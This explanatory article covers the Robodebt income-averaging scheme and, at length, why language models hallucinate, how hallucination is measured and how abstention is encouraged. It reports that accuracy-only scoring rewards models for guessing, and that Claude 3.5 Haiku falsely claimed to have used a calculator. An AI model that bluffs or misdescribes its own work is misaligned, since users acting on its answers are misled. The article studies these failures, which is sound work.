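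Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives A$500 in income support in each. She then finds a job, leaves income support and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her yearly earnings are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 per fortnight. She truthfully reported zero earnings while she was studying, but the system applies the yearly average to those fortnights and records A$1,000 of undeclared income in each. If support falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights and demands A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

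Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University points out that this excludes many people without standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about the method in 2017. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

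*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the results were frequently inaccurate. In 2020 the government decided to cut to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. Some of the people may really have received too much, so the cancellations don't show how often the rule accused people wrongly.

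Officials had several chances to stop the scheme. In 2014, before it began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The government paused the scheme in January 2017 after heavy public criticism. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. It continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful.

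The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because the admissible evidence did not meet the criminal standard of proof.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission later recommended that officials report such rulings to senior staff and that the tribunal's successor publish important ones. It also recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

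The rule was certain to produce false debts, because a yearly total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But the mismatch could have been a reasonable reason to inquire. If officials had asked employers for payslips before demanding money, they would have found that the student owed nothing. Instead, they made recipients disprove the inference, and some were unable to respond because of disability or distress. The institution therefore bears most of the blame for the harm, since it adopted the rule against legal advice and kept using it for years after its errors were public.

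### Whether people would do better

People make mistakes too, perhaps more than algorithms do. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared expert judgement with formulas in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. There was little difference in many of the rest. This is good evidence against assuming that a doctor's unaided judgement is safer, but an average over many formulas doesn't show that any particular one is accurate.

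Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the 2021 study, the first version of the sepsis program identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in good time. For the rest, it either missed the sepsis or added little to what doctors were already doing. When the second version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, depending on the health system. That could be an advantage, though a doctor may suspect sepsis before placing an order. The researchers also defined sepsis partly by whether staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the study can't count patients whom both the doctors and the program missed.

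Putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't necessarily correct an algorithm's mistake. In Obermeyer's study, primary care doctors could consider whether patients with moderately high risk scores should join the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of scores but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Picking the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors had access to information from medical records that the score did not reflect, but changing what the algorithm predicted would have corrected far more of the bias than their review did.

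## Why language models state falsehoods

A language model learns to produce plausible text, and false statements about obscure subjects are often as plausible as true ones. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that some hallucination is therefore unavoidable after pretraining, and that it persists because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

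A revised version appeared in the journal *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It begins with three chatbots' answers to the question of what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it didn't know.

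### From generating statements to judging them

Large models rarely misspell words, but they often get birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues use pet photographs to explain the difference. Given millions of labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, even a very advanced program would keep making errors, because nothing in a picture shows when the pet was born.

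To make this exact, the researchers turn a language model into a classifier. Take a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones ($V$) and errors ($E$). A base model, one that has been through pretraining only, gives each statement a probability. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test statements follow the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. If the classifier is wrong on a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in what the model generates satisfies

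$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. When $\delta$ is small and errors far outnumber valid statements, a model that generated only valid statements could also be used to distinguish valid statements from errors accurately. If that distinction is impossible to make under these conditions, the model must therefore generate some errors.

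The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. A wrongly accepted error has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that weight. A wrongly rejected statement is a true one to which the model gives a low probability. If the model is calibrated, the total probability of all its low-probability statements is about the same as under the training distribution. The valid statements among them have a combined probability of at most $|V|/|E|$ under the model, so the rest of the total must come from errors.

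Suppose the training text contains nothing about a certain person's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 possible dates, one valid and 364 wrong, a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. The true date makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}=1/2$. With $\delta=0$, the bound is $1-1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

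A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the model gives no probability to the dates that fill the training text, so its $\delta$ is large. Pretraining tends to reduce $\delta$, because if a base model gave too little or too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities up or down would reduce its loss. Kalai and colleagues cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and add that later training can disturb this calibration.

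### The singleton rate

Some facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text helps to predict them. For these facts, the researchers derive a bound from the singleton rate, which a developer could measure. This rate is the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once, excluding statements such as "I don't know".

If a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of any further birthday statements would then concern people whose birthday is not in the text. The model may well have learned the 20 million dates that appear once, but their number indicates how much is missing. A calibrated base model still gives dates about as often as the training text does, so it should get about 20% or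 more of them wrong.

With $N$ training statements and at least $|E|$ wrong answers to each question, the full result is

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. For the 100 million birthdays and a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of about 18%. With only a million statements the guarantee would fall to about 8%, although the singleton rate would still be 20%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher. They cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the relationship.

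The theory fits the capitals of countries, which appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. It fits references to books and articles less well. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat these, so few should be singletons, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This doesn't refute a lower bound, but it means the singleton rate doesn't account for many of the errors people complain about.

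Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models. A neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database, even if the titles were in its training text. For a simpler example, an older language program that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If the sentence is equally likely to begin with "She" or "He", the program will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

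The miscount of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" has a similar cause. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right. Other errors come from questions that are too hard for any computer, such as a request to break a strong cipher, and from false statements in the training text.

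### Why guessing survives later training

Developers have reduced hallucination by fine-tuning models to admit ignorance. But they usually compare models by accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, which gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero. A guess therefore never scores worse than saying "I don't know", and its expected score is higher if it has any chance of being right.

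Suppose a wrong answer loses points instead. If the developer wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above $t$, the penalty has to be $t/(1-t)$. For a threshold of 0.75, that is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 in one place, but its formula gives 3.) A model with 60% confidence would then average $0.6-3\times0.4=-0.6$ points by answering, so it should abstain.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | If an error costs 1 point | If an error costs 3 points |
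|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some human exams deduct points for wrong answers but not for blank ones, including entrance exams in India and older versions of the American SAT. Most tests for language models don't. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

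The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a right answer added one point and a wrong answer subtracted one, it would score about −56 per 100 questions, and GPT-5-mini about −5.

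Kalai and colleagues then told the models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. The model's knowledge had not changed, which means that much of its hallucination depended on when it answered.

The researchers also tested whether scoring models by accuracy discourages a fix for errors. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared about the accuracy ranking would have rejected the method. When the scoring deducted one point for each error, the method raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52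 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust. Telling GPT-5 about the one-point penalty raised its score without the repair from 0.05 to 0.18. But when they announced penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough when models overestimate how often they are right.

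The argument about incentives is persuasive, because a developer who selects models by accuracy will tend to select ones that guess. But the survey of tests doesn't measure how much scoring affects what developers train for, and nobody in the study trained a model under the proposed scoring to see whether it hallucinated less. Developers may also want confident answers because customers like them, and a new scoring rule wouldn't remove that motive.

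### Circuits for recognising and declining

The statistical argument applies regardless of how a model works internally. Other researchers have looked for the internal mechanism that determines whether a model answers or declines.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many patterns, some with a recognisable meaning. They found patterns that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a particular athlete or film. Changing these patterns affected whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. The researchers had found the patterns using the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

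In 2025 Anthropic described a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined unfamiliar questions by default. Circuits, or groups of connected components, that responded to known entities could override this default, sometimes wrongly. A famous name such as Michael Jordan's suppresses the refusal, which is appropriate if the question is about basketball. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may also be familiar enough to suppress it, even if the model lacks the fact about him that the user wants. The hospital assistant could fail in this way when asked for a drug's dose for kidney patients, if the drug's name is common in its training text but that dose is not.

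Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or abstain more directly. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with passages that lacked the necessary information. Before each model wrote anything, the researchers compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an admission such as "I don't know". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases.

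The difference between the two scores also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81. The models therefore had some internal information about which questions they couldn't answer, but they still favoured answering 11% to 41% of the unanswerable ones, depending on the model.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and on each of the other main processing blocks in the layers. They trained the gates to favour answering the answerable questions and declining the rest, first with pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close them. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates stayed closed in the first case or open in the second, typically about 5% of all components. Those that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier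 layers than those that promoted declining.

The researchers then amplified each group by up to three times.

| Group amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Components that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Components that promote abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the first group much more strongly almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but amplifying the second group even to 1,000 times its normal strength did not eliminate mistaken answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model hallucinates when the push towards abstention comes too late and is too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering.

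In their removal experiments, taking out the components that promote answering flipped 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, when it should have made the models decline more. The models also became much worse at separating the two kinds of question. These components evidently help a model recognise what it can't answer as well as pushing it to answer, so the picture of two opposing forces is too simple.

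The study covers only questions that the model couldn't answer from the information it was given, or that have no settled answer. It applies to the nurse's case if the retrieved documents don't contain the dose. It doesn't cover questions about someone's birthday, which have a definite answer that the model hasn't learned. The main experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, though the researchers found similar circuits in two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

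### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offer a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define hallucination as any difference between the output of a computable model and that of a computable "ground truth" function, which gives the correct output for every input. A function is computable if some program could produce its outputs.

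The proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard technique in the theory of computation. It lists all the models and all the questions in order, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second question, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
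| Model 3 | No | Yes | **No** |
| Truth | No | No | Yes |

Every model on the list is wrong about at least one question, however long the list is. Better training data or a different design would produce another model on the list, which would also be wrong about at least one question. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that developers can't eliminate hallucination and should aim to reduce and manage it.

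The mathematics is sound, but the result is weaker than the title suggests. The proof treats as truth a function constructed so that the listed models get it wrong, and this function need not resemble anything people ask about. Xu and colleagues state that models will hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers", meaning if they are used to solve every computable problem. They argue that this conclusion applies to the real world because the formal world is part of it. This shows that every model will get some questions wrong, but it doesn't show that those include practical questions such as the dose of a drug.

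Another proof, by Banerjee and colleagues, relies on the fact that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) points out that this too is essentially a diagonal argument. It argues that even if a model is certain to fail on some input, the failure hardly matters if users almost never enter that input. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets Banerjee's argument as mainly about the impossibility of checking every fact in real time, and presents a separate impossibility theorem about how models draw inferences.

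Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. Xu's proof doesn't rule out such a system as a useful safeguard, because Xu's definition also counts "I don't know" as a departure from the truth whenever a question has some other correct answer. Much of the dispute is about whether an abstention counts as a failure, and a nurse who asks for a dose is plainly better off with an abstention than with an invented answer.

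However, the counterexample avoids hallucination by being very limited. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This trade-off seems more relevant to a hospital than the diagonal argument, since it concerns how much an assistant can usefully do before it starts to make things up.

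Kalai and colleagues note that deciding when to abstain can be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with a little Māori must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model will make errors unless it answers only when certain. If it answers whenever its confidence is above 75%, it will be wrong on nearly a quarter of the questions where its confidence is just above that threshold. A hospital could require 99% confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points for each wrong answer, but the assistant would then decline many questions that it could have answered correctly.

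### The objection to the word

The word "hallucination" implies that a model perceives things, and it also suggests illness. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* explains that clinicians most often associate hallucinations with psychotic disorders. The word can also make the error sound like a temporary disturbance, although the model produced the false dose by the same process as its correct ones.

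"Confabulation" comes closer, because in medicine it means filling a gap in memory with an invented account that the speaker doesn't recognise as false. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that are arbitrary or contradict one another when someone repeats the question, as with the three different birthdays.

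Other critics prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Anthropic's researchers used the word when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have worked out a cosine with a calculator it didn't have. The term suits a system that developers have rewarded for guessing, and it doesn't suggest illness. But it fits less well with the evidence that models contain signals of which questions they can't answer, and that these signals affect whether they decline to answer. It may also suggest an attitude towards truth that a model doesn't have.

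The choice of word affects what people measure and try to fix. Someone looking for confabulation in the narrow sense would ask the same question several times and count the contradictions, but this would miss an error the model repeats every time, such as the same wrong dose. Someone who thinks of the problem as bullshit is more likely to examine what the developer rewarded the model for. "Hallucination" covers both cases, which is one reason two studies can report very different rates for the same model.

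## How hallucination is measured and reduced

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one, and researchers count both in different ways. Some count every false statement as an error, while others count every statement that a supplied text doesn't support. Some divide by all the questions they asked, and others divide by only the questions the model answered. The rate also depends on how hard the questions are and who grades the answers.

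### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose two models each get 40 out of 100 questions right. The first answers every question, so it gets the other 60 wrong. The second declines to answer 50 questions and gets 10 wrong.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 |
| Errors per question asked | 60% | 10% |
| Errors per question answered | 60% | 20% |
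| Errors per question not answered correctly | 100% | 17% |

The two models are equally accurate. A hospital can use the errors per question asked to estimate how many false answers its staff will receive. For a nurse who already has an answer on her screen, the more useful figure is the errors per question answered, which is 20% even for the cautious model. The last row shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, calls this the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where partly right answers also count as not correct.

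The choice matters for real models too. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini made about 21 errors per 100 questions asked and o4-mini made about 77. Counting only the questions each model answered, the error rates were 57% and 79%, so an answer from GPT-5-mini was more likely to be wrong than right. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because SimpleQA's developers kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

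### What the tests ask

Short factual questions are the easiest to mark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used an AI agent to write 6,000 of them from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in areas such as health, law and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Generating questions automatically makes a large test affordable, but a faulty question can cause a correct answer to be counted as a hallucination. For version 1.1 in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous or incorrect questions and removed those that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points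 on average, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public ones.

Other tests use questions about things that don't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 62,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Battle for Wagner", by recombining pieces of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They counted every reply as a hallucination unless the model abstained, since there should be nothing true to say about an invented thing.

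Jung and Gonen found that six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated 33.4% of the time on average when asked what an invented thing meant, and 16.2% when asked whether it existed. A question about meaning assumes that the thing exists, and the models often answered as if it did. Rates varied widely between models, with Gemma 3 at 73.3% and Llama 3.1 at 7.3%, though models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Jung and Gonen also tested 15 other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on parts of the benchmark. None was a leading model by the time the paper appeared in June 2026.

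A phrase can be absent from a large collection of text and still make sense. One of PhantomBench's invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could reasonably explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug, but PhantomBench would count that explanation as a hallucination.

In a test of faithfulness, researchers give the model a text and check its output against that text alone. If the hospital assistant summarises a referral letter and adds the right kidney dose from memory, the summary is unfaithful even though the dose is correct. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs, applies this idea to long legal documents, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Three judges mark each piece of work, whereas an earlier version relied on a single language model. Work that contains a material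 hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

For long answers, evaluators must also choose between a hallucination rate per claim and a rate per answer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one falsehood. OpenAI's HealthBench instead grades 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. The grade covers the overall quality of the advice, so it isn't a hallucination rate.

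### Results for leading models

The original AA-Omniscience questions were in use for almost a year, and the top net scores rose during that time. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 43 in August, and GPT-6 Astra scored 44 in September. This trend can't be extended back to 2023 because scores from then are based on different questions.

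The table covers models without access to search. Artificial Analysis published the accuracy figures and either a net score or a hallucination rate. The other figures are calculated from these and may be off by a few points because of rounding.

| Model | Result from | Accuracy | Errors per question asked | Errors per question not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
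| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 41% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 8% | 15% |

Anthropic's models show why the last column is easy to misread. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose from about 49% to 73%, yet wrong answers fell from 31 to 24 per 100 questions. The newer model knew much more, so there were fewer questions left to get wrong, but it guessed on most of those. (Artificial Analysis ran the Fable models with another Claude model as a fallback.)

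Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports nearly equal net scores for Argon (42) and GPT-6 Astra (43), although Astra answers more often. Per 100 questions, Astra gives about 13 more right answers than Argon and 11 more wrong ones. Someone who can check each answer quickly might prefer Astra, but for questions about drug doses it is clearly better to leave more unanswered, as Argon does.

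A low hallucination rate is not enough to recommend a model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* recorded the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. It must decline or only partly answer almost every question it can't get right, and a model of that size probably can't get many right. Grok 4.20 set an earlier record of 22%, down from 64% for Grok 4, but The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that it was well behind the leaders on general ability.

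At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on the revised questions, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies an accuracy of about 59% and roughly five wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, down from 15% on the original questions. The drop is most likely due to the change of questions, so it shouldn't be taken as an improvement in the model. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

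### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval gives a model sources to answer from, and citations let readers check the answer. The startup Oumi tested this for the New York Times by asking Google's AI Overviews the SimpleQA questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were right with Gemini 2, and 91% after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Without search, o4-mini answered about 21% of the same questions correctly. Differences between the models explain some of the gap, but retrieval probably accounts for much of it.

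The citations got worse over the same period. The linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the right answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. The share of all answers that were both right and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. This may be because the newer model answered more often from memory and the system then attached pages on the same subject.

The system can also find a good page and still give a wrong answer. It found the right tourism website when asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, but answered with the Neuse River instead of the Little River. It also found the page listing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

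Google called the study flawed, saying that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also used its own AI model to check the answers, and that model makes mistakes. But the same model checked both rounds, so its mistakes would explain the fall in support only if Gemini 3's answers were harder for it to judge. Retrieval takes extra time and computing, and it exposes a model to false pages it would not otherwise read.

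### Semantic entropy

A model that is making up an answer will often give a different one the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their software asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "50 mg" and "the dose is fifty milligrams" count as one. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, a simple version of the entropy is

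$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

It is zero when all the answers agree, and rises as they scatter. Suppose the hospital's software asks for the kidney dose ten times.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 50 mg nine times, 500 mg once | 0.33 |
| 50 mg four times, 500 mg three times, 25 mg twice, 100 mg once | 1.28 |
| 500 mg ten times | 0 |

If the hospital withheld any answer with an entropy above 1, the nurse would get 50 mg in the first case and no dose in the second. Grouping by meaning matters because models vary their wording. If all ten answers in the first case were worded differently, an entropy based on exact wording would be $\ln 10$, or 2.3, and the software would withhold a good answer.

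The method misses the third case because the software treats consistent answers as a good sign, even when they are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, by which they mean arbitrary errors.

In tests of six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple mathematics, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. This is a useful improvement, but any threshold that accepted most right answers would also accept many wrong ones. The models tested are now old. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and another model has to compare their meanings. A hospital could use this method to check doses, but a search engine probably could not run it on every query.

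### Training and telling a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model to abstain. One way is to ask it many questions with known answers, find those it usually gets wrong, and fine-tune it to answer them with "I don't know". Another is to use a score that penalises wrong answers as the training reward. In both cases the model has to learn to recognise questions it is likely to get wrong. If it instead learns to refuse certain topics, it will also decline questions it could have answered.

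The best available evidence comes from comparing successive models. Per 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini gave about 5 fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones than o4-mini. Per 100 of the original AA-Omniscience questions, Gemini 4 Argon gave 5 fewer right answers and about 14 fewer wrong ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Both trade-offs look good for anyone who would act on the answers. But the models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of abstention training.

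Telling an existing model to abstain takes far fewer resources. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested this instruction on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions, ten of which could be answered from the supplied text. For the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or the prompt demanded a confident answer without giving enough information. Hintsanen compared the instruction with a gate, a program that blocks weakly supported answers.

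| Share of answers that were hallucinations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the instruction, but it also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each decline one of the ten answerable questions. With only ten such questions, the true rate of needless refusals could be much lower or higher than 10%.

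The gate works from outside the model. It scores how far three answers agree ($A$), how stable the answer is when the question is reworded ($P$), and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text ($C$). It blocks the answer if

$$1-\frac{A+P+C}{3}>0.55.$$

The gate never blocked an answerable question, but when two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still gave an unsupported answer to seven questions in ten, relying on one source and ignoring the other. The lowest scores Hintsanen reports for these cases are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which together give 0.54, just under the limit. An assistant with two conflicting dosing guides would fail in the same way. The instruction helped when sources conflicted because it told the model to consider whether the evidence was good enough.

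In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 general-knowledge questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination. The instruction made GPT-4o abstain every time but GPT-3.5-turbo only 62 times, while the gate blocked at least 98 answers from each model. This is a fair test of whether a system abstains when told to, but a poor measure of truthfulness because some of the blocked answers were probably right.

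### Checking by a second model

A second model can read a draft answer, split it into claims and compare each with the sources. Because the checker did not write the answer, it can catch errors such as the wrong river in Goldsboro. Alber and colleagues' check for medical misinformation works similarly, but compares claims with a database instead of documents.

Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 1,000 answers, 80 of them wrong. A checker that catches 75% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones would stop 60 errors and let 20 through. It would also flag 46 right answers, so 43% of its alarms would be false. If the hospital improved the assistant until only 20 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the same checker would stop 15 errors and flag 49 right answers, and staff could reasonably start to ignore it.

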